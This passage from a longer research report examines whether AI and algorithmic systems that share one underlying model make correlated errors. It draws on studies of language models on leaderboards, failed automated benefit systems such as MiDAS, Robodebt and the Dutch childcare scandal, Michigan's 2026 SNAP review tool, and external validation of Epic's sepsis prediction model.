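| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on errors more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more, but on Hugging Face each factor added only about 7 or 8 percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between 42% and 13%. Changing supplier would therefore remove only part of the overlap. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. If every state upgrades to a better model, each may make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be the same.

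A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a direct relationship between them. A buyer who wanted two independent opinions could easily have chosen that pair.

The researchers also simulated a job market to test the prediction that monoculture harms employers. Twenty language models rated résumés against job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. Among the markets that used language models, firms hired the fewest top candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as predicted. Firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models' ratings were more alike than those of models picked at random, but in this simulation their greater accuracy outweighed that disadvantage.

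These models are now several generations old, but later work reaches similar conclusions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote fails when most of the models choose the same wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews similar evidence and warns that counting providers may overstate how varied a group of models is. It recommends measuring how the models behave relative to each other and checking the results against actual failures.

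Running several copies of one model adds even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents that used the same model made forecasts in a simulated betting market. The average correlation between the errors of two agents on the same model was 0.679. A standard formula for the effective number of independent forecasters is

N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

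With N = 10 and ρ = 0.679, this gives about 1.4. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent was right 70.2% of the time, a gap within the margin of error. Ten states that license one model and write their own instructions for it may be in a similar position, although forecasting is a different task from checking payslips.

### Hard cases or similar models?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of their measure, which treats all wrong answers as equally tempting. Some questions have one wrong answer that is especially tempting. Others may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case the best models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines a related problem, that models can fail together because the questions are hard. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

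Suppose two models each get half the questions on a test right. If all the questions were equally hard and the models had nothing in common, both would be right on 25% and both wrong on 25%, so their results would match on half the test. Now suppose that half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Each model still scores 50%, but their results match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), although neither model influences the other.

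Jo and colleagues allowed for this with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the probability that model j answers question i correctly as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Any agreement beyond what these estimates predict counts as evidence of monoculture. When they applied the method to answers from the same two leaderboards, most of the apparent correlation shrank, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

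That result doesn't prove the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, it rates the questions in that blind spot as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which showed no excess agreement when analyzed alone but began to look alike as other companies' models were added. On the Hugging Face data, the models clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was real. They couldn't tell whether the same was true on HELM.

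Ten states' checkers might all make the same wrong decision about a fruit picker, either because they share a model or because seasonal pay is hard to interpret. In either case, comparing the states' decisions won't reveal the error, but the remedy depends on the cause. Another supplier's product may get her case right if the shared model is at fault. If the case is hard for every model, the agency needs better information, such as a year of payslips or a caseworker's call to the farm.

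### Can operators make their errors more independent?

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer could use the only available set of training data to produce k accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They found that the answer depends on why the models fail.

One cause of shared mistakes is missing information in the training data. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 is a seasonal worker with an unusual pay pattern, and the training data contain 1,000 past claims. The chance that the data include no such worker is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they include none, all the models may misjudge such a worker's claim, because none was trained on a case like it. Training fifty models on the same records doesn't lower that chance. Lowering it to 1% takes about 4,600 claims.

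Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold proved that, in the worst case, reducing the chance that all the models fail a particular person to γ requires a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ), however the developer trains the models. They conclude that running many models provides "false security" in such cases unless the models draw on independent data.

The other cause is luck in training. Many training methods involve random choices, and a model may fail someone only because those choices went badly. Retraining on the same data with fresh random choices then helps. If a single model fails a person with probability q below one half, and ρ measures how often a change of training data would alter the method's answer about that person, the chance that all k models fail her is at most

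(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible training sets. With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and ten models, the bound is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But methods with such a small ρ need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues found that it is usually more efficient to split a large dataset into parts and train one model on each, which fits the earlier finding that models with separate samples fail fewer of the same people.

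A shared foundation model can undo much of this. In an invented example, a foundation model has a 10% chance of being bad at seasonal pay. Checkers built on a bad model fail a fruit picker 90% of the time, compared with 1% for those built on a good one, so the average failure rate is 9.9%. If ten states each build on a separate foundation model, the chance that all ten checkers fail her is about one in ten billion. If they all build on the same one, the chance is about 3.5%, because a single bad model makes every checker 90% likely to fail her. Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that sharing a randomly flawed foundation model can raise the chance of joint failure and never lowers it, provided the states' own training runs are otherwise independent.

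All of these results are mathematical and concern yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer. They also assume that a developer splits the data at random, whereas each state would use its own records. A state with large orchards would have thousands of seasonal workers in its records, so its checker might handle their claims better than a national model does. If a state with few farms had no seasonal workers in its records, its checker would do worse on their claims than one trained on data from the whole country.

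### The reply in favour of one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 theorem, so he is partly qualifying his own earlier work.

They suggest that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove if every firm uses the same algorithm, because the outcome follows directly from one ranking. When firms use different algorithms, who ends up without a job depends on all of their rankings and on the order in which the firms hire, so it may be hard to tell which algorithm was responsible. They have no data on this, but it is plausible for errors that someone already suspects. An auditor can submit two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores, which requires access to the system but no comparison group. Comparing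 places is more useful for finding errors that nobody has thought to test for.

Hedden and Raghavan also question the claim that several algorithms together hold more information than one. In the 2021 model, separate evaluators make independent errors. They call this implausible, since people share biases and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Even if the errors were independent, a single operator could combine all the algorithms into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using noisy estimates of each candidate's value. The ensemble chose the best people, separate algorithms came a close second, and one ordinary algorithm came third. The ensemble did best because it used all the estimates in every decision, while each firm with a separate algorithm used only its own.

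Hedden and Raghavan accept that an ensemble may be impractical, because somebody has to collect the data and build every model, and the last few models may add too little to be worth building. Competing firms have some reason to do this work anyway, since a firm that finds good candidates whom the others overlook can hire them, but a benefit agency makes no profit from finding eligible people whom other agencies have refused. The simulated estimates were also independent, unlike the answers of the 15 models in the Colombian law test, where a majority vote did worse than the best single model. A national ensemble gives every state the same answer, so it leaves no comparison group, although its operator could send cases to a caseworker when the models disagree.

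Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that it explores too little. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone could see all the earlier results, unlucky early results could lead everyone to abandon the better option and never learn that it was better. When people were divided into groups that saw only their own results, some groups kept trying it. The divided population identified the better option more often, and dividing it into more groups made failure less likely. A benefit checker can create the same problem, because an agency that refuses every seasonal worker with a high score never learns how many of them were eligible. The simulation counts a run as a success if the groups' combined results favour the better option, but it doesn't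 model how anyone would collect and combine those results.

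## Which failed public systems were found out and stopped, and how fast?

Four failed systems for checking benefit claims are documented well enough to compare. Michigan and Amsterdam each ran their own, while Australia and the Netherlands each ran a national one. Officials wanted the systems to flag people who might be receiving money they weren't entitled to, but all four flagged people who had done nothing wrong.

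| | MiDAS | Smart Check | Robodebt | Dutch childcare risk scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | State of Michigan | City of Amsterdam | Australian government | Dutch tax authority |
| First use | October 2013 | Spring 2023, as a pilot | July 2015 | 2013 |
| Scale | About 40,000 people accused of fraud | About 1,600 applications | About 433,000 people | More than 40,000 parents harmed in the wider scandal |
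| Early warning on record | Spring 2015 | Before the pilot | December 2014 | 2017 |
| Who established the error | Appeal judges, state auditors and the agency's own review | The city's own analysts | A tribunal, the Federal Court and a royal commission | The ombudsman, the data protection authority and a parliamentary committee |
| Stopped | August 2015 | November 2023 | November 2019 | Nationality removed from the score by early 2019 |
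| Redress | Refunds from 2017; $20 million settlement approved in 2024 | None announced | Refunds from 2020; settlements in 2021 and 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |

The local systems in this group stopped sooner and affected fewer people. Michigan's system made automatic fraud decisions for 22 months, while Australia's ran for more than four years. It is much harder to establish whether local control was the reason.

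### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. The Michigan Court of Appeals said in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity* that the agency began using its fraud detection software in October 2013 to search people's records for discrepancies. The recession had drained the unemployment programme, and the state wanted to cut spending, according to Fast Company's *States are turning their public benefits systems over to AI*.

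Many of the discrepancies came from how the software calculated income. It averaged a claimant's whole income instead of looking at individual paychecks, according to an advocacy group cited in States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In a hypothetical example, a man earns $6,000 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and correctly claims benefits for the other nine. If the software spreads his $6,000 over the quarter, he seems to have earned about $460 a week while claiming to be out of work.

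A letter could have cleared this up. But according to the Michigan AFL-CIO's *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, the agency sent its questions to an electronic mailbox, often six months or more after the person had gone back to work. The union federation is a critic of the agency, but other accounts agree on the main points. People had ten days to respond, and if they didn't, the software recorded a finding of fraud. The penalty was 400% of the alleged overpayment plus 12% interest, so an alleged overpayment of $3,000 became a demand for $15,000 before interest. Most people learned of the accusation when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages.

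Published counts of the false accusations differ because they cover different sets of cases. States Newsroom reported that the state charged more than 40,000 people in the first two years, and that a review of 22,000 cases, which it attributed to the Auditor General, found no fraud in 93% of them. Fast Company counted nearly 63,000 cases, about 70% of them false. That matches the combined error rate in figures the agency released in 2017, which show that 85% of roughly 40,000 cases decided by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,600 in which staff played some part. Staff involvement roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half of those accusations were still wrong.

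The trouble first showed in the appeal system. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time even in cases that didn't involve fraud. The station began reporting on innocent people accused of fraud around that spring, and lawyers sued in federal court at about the same time.

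The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015. The Michigan Auditor General's report, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), came out six months later, so the audit can't have caused the decision. A second audit, in April 2016, found that the agency still needed to explain better why it was accusing people, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In 2017 the agency settled the federal suit and agreed to keep the new practices, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

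Compensating victims took far longer than correcting the system. The state announced nearly $21 million in refunds in 2017, but people who had lost homes or credit also wanted compensation for those losses. Their class action accused the agency of violating their right to due process (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the possible class to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many of the earliest victims. It ruled in July 2022 that the plaintiffs could seek money damages, and the state announced a settlement that October (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

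A judge approved a settlement with the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in late January 2024, more than eight years after the agency's automatic decisions had stopped. The $20 million went to about 3,000 people, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. By then, more than 1,000 of the people accused had declared bankruptcy, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

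### Robodebt

Australia made nearly the same arithmetical mistake on a larger scale. Its welfare agency compared the earnings people reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't supply payslips, the agency divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight. As in Michigan, people who had worked only part of the year seemed to have earned money while drawing benefits, and the agency demanded some of those benefits back.

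Australian law based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so average income couldn't prove that anyone owed money. Government lawyers raised this problem in December 2014, seven months before Robodebt began. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme found their advice in departmental files.

The public learned of the problem within a few months of the automated version going national in September 2016, as recipients collected each other's stories online and newspapers printed them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and in April 2017 recommended clearer letters and better service, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had already ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish such decisions and the department didn't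 appeal them, so each ruling helped only the claimant in that case, and other people kept getting letters.

The error was therefore visible by early 2017, since a tribunal member could recognise it and cancel an individual debt. Ministers and senior officials had to decide to correct it, and they had already counted the expected recoveries in the national budget. They did not abandon the practice until November 2019, days before the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato.

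The government said in 2020 that it would refund A$721 million. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement that added A$112 million, and found that the Commonwealth had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The royal commission explained who had known what, but it reported in July 2023, almost four years after the scheme had ended and too late to help stop the harm.

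### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Software was only one of several causes of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and could reclaim it later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

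Parents with high scores faced extra scrutiny, and under the rules a small error could ruin them financially. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill, officials reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Separately, investigators treated whole groups of parents as suspects because they had used the same childcare agency. Nobody knows how many of the victims came to officials' attention through the score, so the figure in the table covers the whole scandal rather than the algorithm alone.

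A lawyer inside the tax authority warned in early 2017 that it had treated one such group of parents wrongly, and her superiors set her advice aside. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same parents that August. The parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and reporters at Trouw and RTL Nieuws needed two more years to get the government to admit how widespread the problem was. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. Recognised victims are entitled to at least €30,000, but many waited years for officials to assess their claims.

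A single test case ended the practice in the Australian scandal, but in the Dutch one judges upheld the harsh rule for years, and the committee criticised them for it.

### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid such harm with Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged some for investigation. The city left out nationality, age and gender and chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw obtained access to the project and published its history in 2025.

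The city's analysts tested the model on past cases and found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. They changed the weights given to different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. A residents' council that advises the city on welfare still objected to the project, arguing that applicants would be treated as suspects.

In 2023 the city tested the model on real applications for three months to decide whether to continue with it. The bias returned, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers did and was no better at finding genuine problems. The responsible alderman ended the project that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000 on it.

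Amsterdam stopped its system the fastest of the four, but a national agency could have done the same. The city was able to stop quickly because it had measured errors by group before the launch, measured them again in a small trial, and treated a bad result as a reason to stop. Its politicians had also seen the national childcare scandal, which made them more wary than officials in Michigan had been ten years earlier.

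### What exposed the errors

Nobody found the error in any of the four cases by comparing one jurisdiction with another. In Michigan and Australia, people found it by comparing the agency's claim with a payslip. In the Netherlands, lawyers and reporters assembled individual files until they saw a pattern. In Amsterdam, analysts compared the model's flags with the results of investigations. The comparison of counties revealed a lot about Indiana's welfare automation, but it came long after complaints had ended that project.

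This weakens one argument for distributed deployment, but only for errors that victims can recognize and have a reason to fight, such as false accusations of fraud. A comparison group is more useful when victims may never learn that the system failed them, as when a family gives up on an application because of lost documents.

The four cases fit the argument that local operation limits how many people a mistake affects. Robodebt affected about eleven times as many people as MiDAS accused, although Australia has only two and a half times Michigan's population. But part of that difference is because Robodebt covered several kinds of benefit, while MiDAS covered only unemployment insurance.

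The dates of the early warnings are even less comparable. The Australian record starts before the launch because a royal commission could compel officials to hand over their legal advice. No such inquiry has published what Michigan's officials knew. Gongwer, a political news service in Lansing, wrote after the court's 2019 ruling that the state had "never really said what went wrong". If someone searched Michigan's files as thoroughly, they might find a warning from before spring 2015, and the local system would look slower to respond.

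### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab, a research group that studies how governments use data, offers a larger collection of cases. It identified 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. To find them, the researchers asked experts and searched news reports, government documents and websites in 2020. The report's detailed case studies include MiDAS and Robodebt. Its Dutch case is SyRI, a separate fraud detection system that a court found in 2020 to violate human rights.

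Governments stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums. Of the 31 systems in use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative media coverage, and governments cancelled 18 because of an official review or legal challenge. Some systems are in both groups.

The reasons for all 61 decisions overlap too, with 147 recorded in total, or about 2.4 for each system. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 decisions, criticism or protest by civil society groups to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Legal action includes city council ordinances banning facial recognition or predictive policing, which were passed in nine of the 19 cases.

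More than a quarter of the cases on the list concern facial recognition. In sixteen, government agencies decided to stop using it, and in another, the company Clearview AI decided to stop selling it in Canada. Redden and colleagues also identified 13 American cities that had banned it. They coded many such bans as pre-emptive, but noted that police in some of those cities may already have tried it. These categories overlap, and the researchers gave no separate total for bans. A city that bans facial recognition before its police use it has made a local decision, but it hasn't found and corrected an error in its own system.

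The study's case studies give start and end years for twelve systems, which allow a rough comparison of how quickly local and national systems stopped, though the study doesn't make one itself. Nine were local or state systems, with a median span of four years, ranging from one year for a child-welfare model in the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe to eleven for the PredPol predictive policing software in Los Angeles. The three national systems lasted three, three and six years. Some of the spans include years of planning, and twelve cases are far too few to show that national systems stop sooner. But they are a reason to be cautious about concluding from Michigan and Amsterdam that local systems do.

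### The systems missing from the list

A list of discovered failures can mislead even if every date on it is right. Suppose a country has 100 faulty local systems and five faulty national ones. People find and stop 20 of the local systems, each within two years, and all five national ones after four years. The list would show local systems being stopped at least twice as fast, but it would omit the 80 faulty local systems still running.

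Most governments Redden and colleagues studied kept no public register of automated systems, so nobody knows how many were running or how many had undetected errors. National failures also attract more attention. Newspapers and law firms are more likely to take up a mistake that affects hundreds of thousands of people than a similar fault in a small town, which might affect only a dozen puzzled claimants who never meet. A search of news reports will also miss most systems that were cancelled without press coverage, so the study can't show how often that happens.

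Michigan's main eligibility system, Bridges, may have had an error that went unnoticed for years. KFF Health News' *I just wanted to give up* (2026) reports that the system, which Deloitte has operated under contracts dating from 2006, has wrongly denied disabled people Medicaid or directed them to more limited coverage. The reporters relied on patients' letters, interviews with lawyers and emails obtained through records requests. Deloitte said it had found no fault that routinely caused such denials, and the state said it knew of no systemic problem. If the reporters are right, a state agency didn't recognise the error even though it had its own system, the authority to change it and people complaining about it.

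### Michigan in 2026

The same department now uses AI to review food-stamp cases. In March 2026 its chief operating officer, David Knezek, told a state senate subcommittee about a new tool that flags possible mistakes in a case before benefits are paid. The department later told States Newsroom that the tool runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications. A spokesperson said eligibility staff "remains responsible for all case decisions".

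The department has a financial reason to move quickly. Under a 2025 federal law, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of food stamps, which the federal government used to cover in full. Michigan's rate was 9.53% in fiscal year 2024 and 9.89% in 2025, and the penalty could reach $300 million, according to *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026).

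That rate covers payments that were too high or too low, but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. Officials therefore can't detect the most harmful kind of mistake from the number they watch most closely. The ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) argues that this omission gives the state an incentive to err on the side of refusal. In Indiana, overpayments fell while some of the neediest recipients left the programme.

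Knezek said the tool had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months. Michigan Public quoted him as saying that in about 1,500 case reads it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors, or roughly $100 a case. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* attributes the same sum to all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than $9 a case. The figures don't show how many of these potential errors a caseworker confirmed.

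MiDAS was so destructive because it treated discrepancies as fraud. The new tool has an easier job as long as officials treat its flags as possible mistakes. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that fraud is rare, which makes false alarms common. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 100 are fraudulent, and a tool catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 fraudulent cases and 495 honest ones, so about 85% of its accusations are false. If the same tool looked for ordinary payment mistakes, and 1,000 of the cases contained one, it would flag 900 real mistakes and 450 correct cases, so only a third of its flags would be wrong. Knezek told the senators that the new tool would find cases likely to contain payment errors, but he also said it could target those "most likely for fraud".

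Some things have changed since MiDAS. The department says a person now decides every case. The review comes before payment, so a wrongly flagged claimant may face a delay or a refusal, but not a demand for five times the money years later. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) also covers this kind of tool. As the ACLU of Michigan reads that guidance, a state needs federal approval before it uses machine learning to assess food-stamp cases, and it must explain how it will monitor accuracy and audit individual decisions. The ACLU doesn't know whether Michigan applied for approval.

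Human review is the most important of these safeguards and the hardest to judge from outside. The reforms of 2015 and 2017 bound the unemployment agency, not the department that handles food stamps. Even under MiDAS, 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff were wrong. A caseworker may defer to the software if they see only a flag, have many files to get through and know that the state will pay for overpayments. The ACLU therefore asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning, along with its test results, records of wrong outputs and error rates for applicants with limited English. It also asked how many reviewed applications ended in a grant, a denial or a recalculation.

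Outsiders began asking questions about the new tool within months, whereas MiDAS had run for about a year and a half before the local television reports. They could ask because an official had praised the tool at a public hearing. The department tells applicants only that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes". Jennifer Lord, who represented MiDAS victims in the class action, said her efforts to get legal limits on the use of AI in public services had so far failed. Blake reported that state officials have not disclosed how often the new tool flags a correct case.

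## Can local operators catch the errors of a system they did not build?

Michigan's food-stamp department didn't build the Google platform behind its new review tool, and most operators are in a similar position. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of the American hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records. The supplier can see the model's code and training data, but it usually can't see what happened to patients after the model scored them, as the hospital can.

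### Why the same model works better in some places

Local validation means testing a system on the data and population of the place where it will be used. Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, warned against "blind" acceptance of tests from other settings, because populations, working practices, hardware and data differ.

In an invented example, a hospital model gives each patient a percentage risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the ten patients on a ward, the two who develop sepsis score 60 and 30, and the other eight score 40, 35, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 5.

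Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients correctly. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Random scoring would get an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The ward has 16 possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and the model ranks 14 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.875.

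Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. The ten scores add up to 200%, so the model predicts two cases, which matches the actual number. A full check would repeat this for patients with low, medium and high scores. The number of false alarms depends on the alert threshold. If the nurses get an alert for every score of 30 or more, they get four alerts, two of them false.

A second hospital buys the same model. It also has two patients with sepsis, who score 60 and 30, but it has sixteen without it, two for each of the eight in the first hospital.

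| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 2 of 10 | 2 of 18 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Cases the scores predict | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Alerts at a threshold of 30 | 4 | 6 |
| False alerts | 2 | 4 |

The model ranks patients equally well at both hospitals, but at the second it overstates the risk by about half, and two-thirds of its alerts are false. A supplier that advertised only the AUROC would be giving both hospitals accurate information, but the second could not learn of these errors from it.

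Record-keeping and working practices can also change the ranking. A model trained on billing codes has partly learned how certain hospitals bill, and one that uses antibiotic orders as a warning sign depends on how quickly doctors write them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital records software, released a sepsis model in 2018. It scored patients every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

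Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used records of 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%), and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* noted that the alert threshold, a score of 6, was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total, and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. It caught 843 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight to find one case. Doctors had also recognised many of the 843 themselves,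 and only 183 of the 843 hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from what each counted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, but doctors sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients.

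The model's performance also varied widely outside Michigan, though Michigan might have been an unusual hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, cites outside tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's prediction tools scored lower and more variably in outside tests than in the company's own.

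Epic defended the model in a statement at the time. In November 2022 it released a second version, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as a set of decision trees trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also train it on data from their own past patients. The redesign addressed several of the critics' complaints about method, though this doesn't prove the Michigan paper caused it.

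### Testing the second version

Epic's own tests of the new version at three sites gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had first trained it on their own records. It did better than the old version at every site. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold at the score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

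| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Of the four sites, MetroHealth had the scores that best ranked patients by risk, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

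A hospital's working practices can limit a model. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can get one. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of the total.

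They suggest two more reasons for the differences. The model seems better at spotting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that begin in hospital. It also did worse at Michigan and Oregon, which treat more complicated patients.

The results may somewhat overstate the model's performance. A doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify sepsis, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their past levels after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. All four sites had retrained the model, so the study also can't show how well it works in a hospital that installs it without retraining.

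The new version's measured performance also depends on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from researchers at Tufts, found an AUROC of 0.86 when the model was judged once per patient and 0.62 when every prediction was judged separately. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. A per-patient test can credit the model for its highest score in a whole stay, but a nurse has to decide how to respond to the current score.

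By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Michigan Medicine used the old version's alerts until it switched in late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism. Even a hospital that finds an error can be slow to act on it, and switching off a poor alarm may leave the staff with no alarm at all.

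### Which hospitals test their models?

Michigan had researchers who could run such a test. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*).

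Chang and colleagues at the federal government's health technology office analysed the same survey and its 2024 successor. The share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, but the increase was uneven.

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 71% | 57% |
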